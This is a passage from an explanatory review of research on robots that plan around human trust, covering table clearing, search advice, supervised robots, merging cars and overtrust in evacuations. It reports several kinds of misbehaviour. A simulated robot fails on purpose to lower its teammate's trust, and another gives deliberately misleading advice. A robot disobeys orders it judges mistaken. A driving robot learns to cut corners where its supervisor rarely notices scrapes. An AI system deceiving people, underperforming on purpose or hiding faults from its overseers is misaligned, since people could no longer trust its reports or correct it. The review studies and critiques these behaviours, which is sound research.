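The robot gets one point for moving the bottle, whether it does so before or after moving the glass. Moving the bottle first adds another 0.42 points because its teammate is then more likely to let it move the glass. A planner that ignored trust would put the chance of her allowing this at 55% in both cases, so it would rate the two orders equally.

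### Learning how people respond

Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people online to replace these invented numbers. Participants watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and saw the result. They answered Muir's four questions about trust before the task and after every object. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed.

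The researchers fitted a simple formula for each kind of event, such as the robot succeeding with a bottle or the person taking the glass:

new trust = *a* × old trust + *b*, plus random variation

People trusted the robot more after it succeeded and less after it failed. The more someone trusted the robot, the more trust they lost when it failed. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

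A second formula predicts whether the person intervenes. It assumes that she has her own estimate of the robot's chance of success with each object, which rises with her trust, and that she uses it to work out the expected points:

chance of letting the robot carry on = 1 / (1 + exp(−expected points))

The formula gives these results for three possible estimates:

| Object | She thinks it succeeds 50% of the time | 75% | 90% |
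|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Can | 27% | 62% | 80% |
| Glass | 5% | 50% | 86% |

Trust greatly affects what happens with the glass but has little effect on what happens with a bottle, so bottles are a good place to start. Under the formula, even someone certain that the robot would succeed would take a bottle away from it 27% of the time, because one point is too little to make her choice reliable.

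The evidence that trust improves these predictions is weak. The model with trust fitted people's choices better than one in which their estimates never changed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it has three more parameters, and by a rough calculation an improvement of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The tests with people therefore matter more than the fit.

### Bottles first, glass last

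In the tests, 201 people worked with a robot online and 20 worked with a real arm. For about half of each group, the robot used the trust-aware planner, and for the others it used a planner that ignored trust. The robot always succeeded. It had no access to the participants' trust ratings, so it relied on its own estimates.

The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The other robot reached for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Under its model, people would respond the same way no matter when it reached for the glass, so its only reason to start with the glass, the most valuable object, was a discount of 1% per step, which made early points worth slightly more.

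Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher both online (p = 0.006) and with the real arm (p = 0.004), because people intervened less.

| Reduction in interventions | Online | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Glass | 31% | 71% |

Participants' average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. That average doesn't show how much people trusted each robot when it reached for the glass, which is what the trust-building planner's advantage depends on. Trust rose with both robots as they kept succeeding, but the robot using this planner waited for trust to rise before reaching for the glass, while the other reached for it when trust was lowest.

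Chen and colleagues add that early successes raised trust more than later ones, particularly with the can and the glass. People who let the robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust, which made up for those who stopped it. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern was clearest with the real arm, where each robot had only ten teammates.

The experiments show that the order of actions matters, but they provide less support for the planner, because a robot with a fixed rule to do the safest jobs first would have moved the objects in the same order without estimating anyone's trust. The planner should have a clearer advantage when people's trust differs so much that no single order suits them all, but the tests did not separate that advantage from the benefit of starting with the bottles.

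### Failing on purpose

A robot that usually drops the glass needs the opposite plan, because the team does better if the person intervenes. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time, so the team loses an average of 7.8 points each time the person lets it try. The best plan was to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was most likely to stop the robot.

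The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so that it lost little by dropping one. The robot now began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If she intervened, it concluded that her trust was already low and went for the glass. If she let it take the can, it dropped the bottles on purpose to lower her trust, and then reached for the glass, expecting her to step in.

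The second formula shows why the can is a good test. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that she thinks it succeeds 50% or 90% of the time. If she lets it take a bottle, the probability that she thinks 90% rises only to 53%. If she lets it take the can, that probability rises to 75%. Letting it take the glass would raise the probability to 95%, but she would probably lose the glass.

The researchers compared this plan with one designed to maximise trust instead of points. The trust-maximising robot started with the glass, partly because people were likely to stop the robot before they saw it fail, and partly because trust had less room to fall while it was still low. In 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the performance-maximising plan averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising plan averaged −1.65.

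This is good evidence that the most trusted robot isn't always the most useful one, at least within the model. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, about 6% of a standard deviation, because scores varied so much between runs. Both averages are also negative, which is worse than the 0 a person would have scored by clearing the whole table herself. The robot's plan was the best available only because the robot had to try every object. It couldn't leave the glass alone or ask its teammate to take it, and the real arm couldn't speak.

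Chen and colleagues never tested deliberate failure on people, who might not respond as assumed in the simulation. In the closest experiment, from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), ten people used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum. One version of the robot always helped, while the other began by pushing the pendulum off balance so that the person would take over. People got more involved with the second version, but the pendulum spent less time upright. They also believed that keeping the pendulum upright was not this robot's goal, though it was.

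That misunderstanding would matter at the table because the plan depends on the person seeing three dropped bottles as a sign that the robot is clumsy. She might instead decide that it was being careless or working against her, and switch it off. This practical problem is separate from whether a robot should mislead its teammate at all.

### Choosing how much to show

A robot that gives advice can influence trust more openly by changing how much of its evidence it shows. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, used a POMDP for this in an online search task. People searched 15 buildings per mission, half of which contained gunmen. Light armour took 3 seconds to search in and heavy armour 7, but meeting gunmen in light armour cost another 20 seconds. A robot with 70% accuracy recommended which armour to wear, and it could present its advice in three ways:

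- **Low transparency** gave only the finding and the recommendation.
- **Medium transparency** added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed.
- **High transparency** also added seven thermal images, which people could judge for themselves.

More information can help people catch the robot's mistakes, but it takes longer to read. The planner therefore tracked trust and workload, each of which could be low or high. It inferred trust from whether people followed the advice and workload from how long they took to answer. The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people.

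More transparency did not always raise trust. High transparency was usually the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, because people could see when the advice was wrong. Losing trust was often the right result in this task. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of 9 seconds, compared with 7 in heavy armour. Someone who always followed the robot would have averaged 8 seconds per building, slower than someone who always wore heavy armour. The participants did not know how often the robot was wrong, and they needed the extra evidence to judge when light armour was safe.

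The planner had a setting for how much to value good decisions compared with quick ones. When a second lost to a bad decision counted the same as a second spent thinking, the planner never showed the thermal images. When good decisions counted for much more, it showed the images to people who seemed to trust the robot a great deal.

Akash and colleagues tested three settings of the planner on another 197 people. People made the best decisions with a robot that always showed everything, and answered faster with one that always showed the minimum. The planner's results fell between the two. With one of its settings, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The planner lets an engineer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it did not improve both. A robot that showed the images in a random half of the buildings would also fall in between.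 The experiment did not compare the planner with a random mixture like that, so it does not show that estimating trust helps.

The model's hidden trust state also adds little to a record of whether the person agreed, because a person with high trust followed the advice 98% of the time and a person with low trust rejected it 99.7% of the time. Herse, Vitale and Williams, in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, developed a related POMDP that adjusts the features of a recommender system, but tested it only in simulation.

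### Asking for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a simulated robot could ask its human supervisor for help, which the arm at the table could not do. The robot collected items from grocery shelves, and succeeded with 97% of the easy items and 75% of the hard ones, which had something in the way. The team scored 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, and got nothing if the supervisor intervened. If the robot asked the supervisor to fetch the item by remote control, the team scored 1 point.

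A hard item is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average if the supervisor lets the robot try, so asking for help is better unless she is at least 80% likely to let it. According to a model fitted to 33 people, supervisors let the robot try 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. The chance that she lets it try therefore reaches 80% when the robot is about 73% sure that her trust is high. The planner arrived at the same threshold, asking for help with hard items unless it put the probability of high trust above 0.73. It never asked for help with easy items.

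The planner looked many steps ahead and the calculation above covers only the next item, but both give the same threshold. Planning ahead therefore seems to have added little here, and the benefit came from estimating trust.

Eighteen new people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and always tried by itself. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). People also trusted the trust-aware robot more, rating it 50.7 on Schaefer's questionnaire compared with 44.9 for the other (p = 0.03). These results are the best evidence so far that planning with an estimate of trust can help a team.

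However, the comparison robot made the wrong choice by a narrow margin. It calculated that trying a hard item was worth 1.02 points and asking for help was worth 1. If people in the first experiment had intervened on just over 20% of the hard items instead of 18.5%, it would always have asked for help with them. A robot that did so could expect to score about 76 without estimating trust, roughly halfway between the two medians.

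The fitted model also conflicts with the bottles-first strategy. Success with an easy item never turned low trust into high trust, while success with a hard one did so 64% of the time. Perhaps the two tasks involve different kinds of low trust. The people at the table had not yet seen the robot work. Most of the supervisors started with high trust, so low trust usually meant that they had seen the robot fail, and they would not have learned much from another easy success. Asking for help with a hard item restored trust an estimated 13% of the time, but the margin of error is 17 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero.

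Mangalindan and Srivastava extended the planner to supervisors who were also tracking a target on a screen. Median scores were 65.75 with the new planner and 57 with a robot that always tried, and interventions fell from 23 to 16. The study had only five participants, so it shows that the method runs with real people but provides little evidence of how well it works.

### Trust between drivers who compete

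*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) also used a POMDP with trust as a hidden variable, in this case to choose routes for a self-driving car. In its simulator study, people reported their trust continuously by pressing buttons on the steering wheel.

In a more recent experiment, the person and the robot had conflicting goals. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. The car estimated how strongly each driver expected it to give way. Its planner could favour trust, by behaving predictably and signalling that it would give way, or influence, by keeping the driver unsure what it would do. An adaptive version switched to influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merge attempts had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it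 to give way.

Each participant faced 20 merges with each version. Drivers learned to take advantage of the predictable car and got further ahead of it as the merges went on. The adaptive car held drivers back about as well as the car that always favoured influence. But median trust on a 1-to-7 scale was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the adaptive car and 2 for the car that always favoured influence.

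Mun and colleagues present the adaptive car as a way to keep influence while losing less trust. The difference between 3 and 2 was statistically significant, but 3 is still below the middle of the scale. The result also shows how much the table-clearing planner depends on a shared goal. Being predictable doesn't put the robot at a disadvantage when it and the person get the same points, but when they are competing for the same stretch of road, the predictability that makes people trust the robot can also let them take advantage of it.

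### What the planners leave out

The table-clearing planner uses one number for trust in the whole robot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a version with several dimensions might be more accurate, and the experiments by Soh and colleagues on trust in different tasks support this. Webb and Hunt describe trust in a team as having many facets that vary with the situation. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), however, says that one shared level of trust may be enough if the model predicts people's choices separately for each thing the robot does. This would be easier to fit than a model with several dimensions of trust, which matters because many of these planners already reduce trust to two levels to limit the data and computing they need.

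Like the Beta-distribution model, the planner assumes that the robot's abilities stay the same. If the gripper wore out but the planner still assumed it could handle the glass, the robot would build up the person's trust and then break the glass. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the robot's abilities to the quantities the POMDP tracks, but the robot would then have to learn about both itself and its teammate from the same few events.

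The researchers set the points by hand and told the participants that a broken glass loses 9 points. At home, the glass might be cheap or an heirloom, and the threshold for letting the robot try would change. With a penalty of 27 points, the robot would need a 90% chance of success instead of 75%. Chen and colleagues propose learning the reward from demonstrations. Webb and Hunt would instead let the robot's independence vary, so that people remain responsible for decisions that involve value judgements.

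The quality of a robot's plan depends on its model of the person, and these models vary widely between studies. The probability that someone starts with high trust was 87% in Akash and colleagues' search task and 82% among the shelf supervisors, but only 6% in the 2025 delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* warns against assuming that a model fitted to route planning will also work for a car's other functions. In a study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), robots planned for a partner who was either cautious or willing to take risks. When the robots assumed the wrong type, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, with both real and simulated people.

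## When the most trusted action is not the most efficient one

The table-clearing robot that tried to maximise trust scored slightly fewer points than the one that tried to maximise points, but it was simulated and kept dropping the glass. Even a robot that is good at its job can face a similar choice, because the best way to do a job sometimes looks like a mistake to the person watching.

### Where the conflict comes from

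The person often knows less than the robot. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover that can carry soil, rock and metal samples together. Its supervisor, an astronaut, thinks it has to empty its store before taking each new sample. If the rover goes straight from one sample to the next, she may stop it because she thinks it has skipped a necessary step. It could empty its store every time to avoid alarming her, but the extra steps would achieve nothing else.

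The person may also weigh goals differently from the robot. If a driving robot gives close passes as little weight as the hurried operator does, it will rate the fast route as efficient. The careful route is better by the cautious operator's weights, so the robot gives up nothing she values by taking it. This kind of conflict is about whose priorities count, and knowing more about the street doesn't entitle the robot to settle it.

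Finally, people may judge a decision by how it turned out. As in the simulated searches with very cautious people, sound advice to use protection can look like a waste of time when the building is empty. The robot could look right more often by recommending protection only when a threat is more likely than not, but the person would then face some threats unprotected.

### Expected plans first, efficient plans later

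Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner deals with the first kind of conflict. For each task, the robot can follow an explicable plan, which matches what the supervisor expects, or an optimal plan, which is the most efficient according to the robot's own information. It can also compromise between the two. The supervisor decides whether to watch the robot, and she watches less often the more she trusts it.

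For example, suppose the expected plan costs 12 and the efficient plan costs 8, but the robot incurs a penalty of 20 if the supervisor stops it.

expected cost of the efficient plan = 8 + 20 × chance of being stopped

The efficient plan has the lower expected cost only if the chance that the human will stop it is below 20%. This threshold assumes that the robot incurs the plan's full cost of 8 even when she interrupts it. If she always interrupted at the halfway point when she did step in, the robot would incur only half that cost, and the threshold would rise to 25%.

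The robot also has to consider how its plan affects later tasks. In the planner's model, a plan the supervisor expects raises her trust by one level. An efficient plan does the same if she doesn't watch it, because she sees only that the robot reached its goal. If she watches an efficient plan, her trust may fall by a level, and this is more likely the more the plan surprises her.

Suppose there are only two levels of trust. The supervisor watches 70% of the time when her trust is low and 10% when it is high, and she stops every efficient plan that she sees. Each time she does so, her trust drops to low or stays there. If her trust starts low, ten tasks have these expected costs:

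| Robot's rule | Expected cost of ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Always follow the expected plan | 120 |
| Always follow the efficient plan | 152 |
| Follow the expected plan when trust is low and the efficient plan when it is high | 103 |

The third rule is the kind of policy the planner usually produces. It is less efficient at the start and after each interruption, so it is most useful in a team that will work together for a while. It also depends on the robot having an accurate model of the task. Zahedi and Sreedharan point out that a robot with uncertain information should account for the risk of failing while nobody is watching.

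### The experiment with the supervised robot

To test the planner, the researchers had people supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds as it moved around a map or fetched coffee. In each round, participants could either watch the robot, and stop it if they chose, or label images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal, lost 200 if it failed, and earned 50 if they stopped it for doing something wrong.

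The participants' map differed from the robot's. In three of the four tasks, the efficient plan looked impossible on their map, and in the fourth it only looked longer than necessary. After every round they answered Muir's questionnaire, and their trust determined which task came next.

| Trust | Cost of the expected plan | Cost of the efficient plan | Plan the trust-aware robot followed |
|---|---|---|---|
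| Lowest quarter of the scale | 8 | 6 | Expected |
| Second quarter | 12 | 6 | Expected |
| Third quarter | 17 | 8 | Efficient |
| Highest quarter | 500 | 19 | Efficient |

The 79 participants were mostly engineering or computer science students. Of these, 24 worked with the trust-aware robot, 18 with one that always followed the expected plan, 17 with one that always followed the efficient plan, and 20 with one that picked between the two plans at random.

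In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that was always efficient. Both differences were significant. Trust rose faster with the robot that always followed the expected plan, though not significantly. But that robot's average total cost, counting the plans and the minutes people spent watching, was 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

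Nearly all of that gap comes from the fourth task, which people who trusted the always-expected robot highly got repeatedly. Each time, the robot followed a plan with a cost of 500 when one with a cost of 19 was available. In the second and third tasks, the expected plan cost about twice as much as the efficient one. If that had been true of the fourth task too, the always-expected robot's total cost would have been about twice the trust-aware robot's, by a rough calculation, instead of 20 times. The experiment shows that a robot can greatly reduce its costs by waiting for trust before it surprises people, but the reduction was this large because the expected plan in the fourth task had such a high cost.

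The researchers also excluded anyone who watched three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot. Judging by the published statistics, about 52 people remained. The exclusions appear to have removed eight of the 18 people with the always-expected robot but only six of the 24 with the trust-aware one. People who trust a robot watch it less, so this rule may have removed the most trusting people, and more of them from some groups than others.

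People also kept watching the robot even when they trusted it highly. Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated from the other three groups that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. With plan costs of 12 and 8 and a penalty of 20, a 23% chance of being watched still makes the efficient plan the worse choice on average if people stop it whenever they see it. A robot should therefore choose an unexpected plan only when it is much more efficient, even if its teammate trusts it highly.

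### Leading a person to a better way of carrying a table

A robot can act without agreement when its supervisor isn't watching, but two teammates carrying a table have to agree on every turn. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied this with a person and HERB, the two-armed robot from the experiments on movement, who have to carry a table through a door together. HERB can sense the door better when facing it, but the person may prefer to turn the table the other way.

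The robot starts by turning the table its own way. If the person turns it the other way, the table doesn't move, and the robot updates its estimate of how likely the person is to switch to the robot's way after a disagreement. It considers five possible values: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If all five are equally likely at first, the average is 50%. The average falls to 25% if the person sticks to their own way after one disagreement, and to 17% if they do so again. Once the robot is fairly sure that the person won't switch, it turns the table their way, since carrying the table awkwardly is better than not moving it.

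The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who chose turns by clicking buttons and saw the results on video. All had initially preferred the other way of carrying the table. Some worked with a robot that always insisted on its own way, and others with one that learned their preference by swapping roles with them.

| Robot | People who ended up carrying the table the robot's way |
|---|---|
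| Always insisted | 100% (they could not finish otherwise) |
| Tried its own way, then gave in if the person insisted | 57% |
| Learned the person's preference | 26% |

People rated the adaptable robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048) and no less trustworthy than the one that learned their preference. On these figures, the adaptable robot also persuaded more people to do the task its way than the robot that followed their preference. However, the study assumed that the robot's way was better and never measured it, because nobody carried a real table. If participants had seen that the robot was right, they might have trusted the insistent one more.

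The robot also needed a good enough model of people. In a pilot with 30 people, the model assumed that they reacted only to the last turn. In 23% of the runs, the robot and the person kept switching at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other, and some participants were very dissatisfied. The main experiment therefore used a model in which people remembered the last three turns.

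Giving in had a drawback that showed up later. In a follow-up, 43 people did the task in two parts. People who had insisted on their own way in the first part trusted the robot more after it gave in. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected this trust to make them more willing to try the robot's way in the second part, but only 13% of them did. Seeing their own way work had also made them more confident.

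In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. Several explained that they knew the robot would eventually move. They had come to trust it to give in, which is different from trusting its judgement about the better way to do a job. For a teammate to follow a robot's lead later, the robot may need to show her that its way works, as well as that it is willing to use hers.

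### A contrary person and a reward for trust

A robot can gain from distrust if people respond by doing the opposite of what it says. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a search of 15 sites in which a robot advises a person on whether to wear protective gear. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust. When she doesn't follow it, a contrary person does the opposite, while an independent one uses her own judgement.

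Suppose a contrary person's trust is 0.2 and the robot wants her to wear the gear. She wears it 20% of the time if the robot recommends it and 80% of the time if the robot advises against it. Advising against it will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers her trust further and makes her easier to steer. Very low trust is therefore as useful to this robot as very high trust, and quicker to reach, because in the model a failure counts twice as much as a success. When trust was near the middle of the scale, the best plan for the mission was often to mislead the person on purpose.

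To prevent this, the researchers gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice raised trust. The bonus was about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 1 by the tenth, so the robot tried to earn trust early and concentrated on the mission later. The table shows average mission losses, which combine injury and time, for a robot with accurate sensors.

| Actual person and starting trust | Robot assumes she is contrary, no bonus | Robot assumes she is contrary, with bonus | Robot assumes she is independent, no bonus |
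|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary, 0.67 | 798 | 801 | 801 |
| Contrary, 0.33 | 768 | 833 | 878 |
| Independent, 0.67 | 716 | 698 | 700 |
| Independent, 0.33 | 809 | 763 | 711 |

When a contrary person started with high trust, the bonus barely increased losses. When she started with low trust, it increased losses by 8%, or by 6% if the robot's sensors were poor. But her trust ended at 0.35 with the bonus, compared with 0.22 without it. Since her trust had started at 0.33, the bonus mostly prevented a loss of trust rather than increasing it.

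The bonus reduced losses when the robot wrongly assumed that an independent person was contrary, because it discouraged bad advice that she would sometimes have followed. But assuming that people are independent is a simpler solution. A robot that assumes this has no reason to mislead anyone, and by these figures it also does best on average unless about 47% or more of the people who distrust it are contrary. Guo and colleagues had no data on how common contrary people are among robots' teammates. They took the idea of such people from research on how people deal with each other.

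Honest advice also sacrificed little here because of the penalties the researchers chose. If the person follows the advice, wearing the gear is best whenever the chance of a threat is above 47%. In the model, trust depends on whether the advice matched what was in the building, so advising the person to wear the gear is most likely to raise trust when that chance is above 50%. The best advice and the advice most likely to raise trust therefore almost never differ. If the penalty for an injury were four times as large, the gear would be worth wearing above about 11%. Between 11% and 50%, the robot would then have to choose between advice that protects the person and advice that will probably look right.

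### Whether people want efficiency or their own way

People may be happy to give up some control if the team works faster. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested this with 24 people who each led a team assembling a Lego model. The other members were a human assistant and a wheeled robot that could only fetch parts. Each participant did the job three times: once assigning all the tasks themselves, once choosing only their own and leaving the rest to the robot, and once letting the robot assign everything.

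| Who assigned the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Robot and participant | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing control. One participant called planning for three workers a headache. Another disagreed, saying there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

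This is good evidence that people don't always want to be in charge, but weaker evidence that efficiency earns trust, because participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Most of the time saved was in planning, so participants may have liked the robot more for sparing them a chore than for speeding up the team. A worker who has spent years learning to plan a production line might feel differently from someone doing it for the first time in a laboratory.

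In a second set of experiments, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues looked at what people want when speed isn't at stake (*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, 2017). Eighteen people said whether they would rather fetch parts or build. They then worked with a robot that gave them mostly the tasks they preferred, one that ignored their preferences and one that gave them mostly the other kind. Although the three schedules took about equally long, people liked the first robot best and the third least.

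Together, the two studies fit the idea that people want their preferences respected but will give up some control for an efficient team. But neither study made participants choose between a task they liked and a faster finish, so they don't show how much extra time people would accept to do a task they prefer.

People can also misjudge how efficient a team is. In another of the 2017 experiments, participants were more likely to think the team had worked as fast as possible when the robot kept them busy with tasks they liked, even though every schedule took about the same time.

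Handing over the planning also left people less aware of their team's work. Gombolay and colleagues stopped 20 people about 200 seconds into the job and asked what each team member was doing. Those whose robot had assigned everything made more mistakes in their answers than those who had shared the decision, with average error scores of 2.13 and 0.67. They also remembered less of what the team had already done than people who had made all the assignments themselves. The fastest arrangement may therefore leave people less able to step in when the robot gets something wrong, so the researchers recommend keeping a person in charge where people are likely to have to step in or where mistakes would be serious.

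### When obedience serves a person badly

A robot can serve a person better by not obeying every order, even though obedience might seem the safest way to keep her trust. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed this mathematically by comparing an obedient robot with one that uses a person's orders as evidence of what she wants and then does whatever fits that evidence best. If the second robot's model of her is correct, its expected results are at least as good as the obedient robot's on every order, and better overall unless she is perfectly rational and always gives the best order.

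Suppose the cautious operator prefers the careful route but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. An obedient robot will take the wrong route on 10% of its drives. The other robot starts with no idea which route she prefers and infers it from her orders. She orders the careful route four times and then the fast one. Each order multiplies the odds that she prefers the route she ordered by nine. The last order cancels one of the first four, leaving odds of 729 to 1 that she prefers the careful route. The robot ignores the last order because it was probably a mistake.

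The proof also shows that the robot must sometimes disobey orders to do better than it would by always following them. A person who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

However, the cautious operator might have ordered the fast route because she had a casualty on board. If the robot's model leaves out casualties, the robot will treat her sensible order as a mistake and drive slowly. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

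Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features that matter to the person. The robot obeys its first few orders, for example the first ten, and finds the preferences that would best explain each one separately. Those preferences should nearly always lead the robot to do what the person ordered. If they often don't, no preferences in its model can explain the orders, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this prevented much of the harm from missing features and did little harm when none were missing.

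The argument leaves out trust. The simulated person keeps giving orders however often the robot ignores them, while a real person might switch the robot off after its first refusal, even if it was right. The table-carrying experiment suggests that people trust an insistent robot less. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now because robots' models of people are unreliable, and the risk to trust is another reason to obey. A later paper, *When Robots Say No*, presents a benchmark for robots that disobey on ethical grounds.

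### When the two conflict and when they do not

Trust and efficiency often don't compete. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, describe a person who doesn't trust a robot with glassware but is happy for it to unload other things from the dishwasher. The robot handles plates most safely, so she can unload the glasses while it unloads the plates and cutlery, and neither has to compromise. The researchers developed a method for learning which part of a job someone wants to do, and it improved results with some simulated partners but not all. Xue (2023), in *Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality*, reports that in a decision-making game, a robot that inferred people's preferences and trust did well at both satisfying those preferences and helping the team perform.

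The merging experiment by Mun and colleagues, in which the person and the robot had different goals, showed the clearest trade-off between trust and performance among the 2025 and 2026 experiments that measured both. Heron and Lau's responsive robot and the lunch-packing robot that Grannen and colleagues tested each improved either trust or performance without reliably changing the other. None of these three studies tested Zahedi and Sreedharan's main idea, that a robot should behave as expected until people trust it and only then surprise them.

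When the conflict arises because the person knows less than the robot, the robot may be able to resolve it by explaining. In the illustration with costs of 12 and 8, an explanation that cost 2 would bring the efficient plan's total to 10, still less than the expected plan's 12. The supervisor would then have no reason to stop the efficient plan. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner allows for such explanations, but the robot in their experiment couldn't give any. A sentence such as "the corridor on your map is blocked" might have made the 500-point plan unnecessary from the first round.

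An explanation helps less when the person judges the robot by results. The robot can tell her how likely a threat is, but after a run of empty buildings she may still feel that it has wasted her time. Showing her its record over many searches, including the injuries that the gear prevented, might work better. An explanation may not help at all if she weighs goals differently from the robot. The cautious operator already knows that the fast route saves eight seconds. She needs the robot to change its weights to match hers, and under those weights the careful route is also the most efficient.

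## Too much trust and the deliberate steering of trust

A robot that adopts the cautious operator's weights gives her good reason to trust it more. But her trust can also rise when its driving hasn't improved, and a robot that learns from her reactions may cause this without anyone intending it.

### How trust can rise while the driving gets worse

Suppose the robot scrapes something on 20% of its drives, and she stops it whenever she sees this. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment, people watched their robot an estimated 72% of the time when they trusted it least and 23% when they trusted it most. At those rates, she would stop 14% of the drives when she trusted the robot least and only 5% when she trusted it most. The robot would have about two thirds fewer interruptions on its record, although it still scraped things just as often.

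If the robot uses this record to choose between two ways of driving, it can end up with the worse one.

| Behaviour | Drives with a scrape | Chance that she notices a scrape | Drives she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late on open streets | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cuts corners behind buildings | 20% | 30% | 6% |

Nobody programmed the robot to hide anything, but it settles on cutting corners because its score includes only the scrapes its teammate notices. Floyd and colleagues' method could have the same problem, since it was designed to correct undertrust and counts every uninterrupted drive as a success.

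Learning from approval has a similar weakness, because people also approve of robots that are good company. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025), participants searched for clues with a robot, then took a reasoning test in which the robot recommended an answer to each question before they gave their own. Nobody told them how well they or the robot had done, so they had little basis for judging its advice except their own reasoning and the robot's manner. A robot that learned from people's ratings in that situation might well learn to be attentive before it learned to give correct answers.

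A partial remedy is to score evidence the person didn't see. The driving robot could count a drive as a success only if its bumper sensors detected no contact, or someone could check recordings of a random sample of drives. That would catch both kinds of scrape in the table, but it takes time, which people hope to save by trusting a robot.

### The evacuation experiment

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that people overtrust robots. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the experiment was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For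 some volunteers the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and for several others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

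In the main comparison, all 26 participants followed the robot, though half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues had expected the bad guidance to discourage people from following. Only 13 people had seen it, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. If bad guidance stopped 20% of people from following the robot, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that all 13 followed it.

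The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory versions with different failures. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that of the 42 volunteers in all versions, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not, which is one person more than in the 2016 figures.

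### Why people may have followed

The researchers first suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Alan Wagner added that people seem to think robots know more than they really do. Either explanation would make this a case of overtrust. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may also lead people to shift responsibility for the decision onto the robot.

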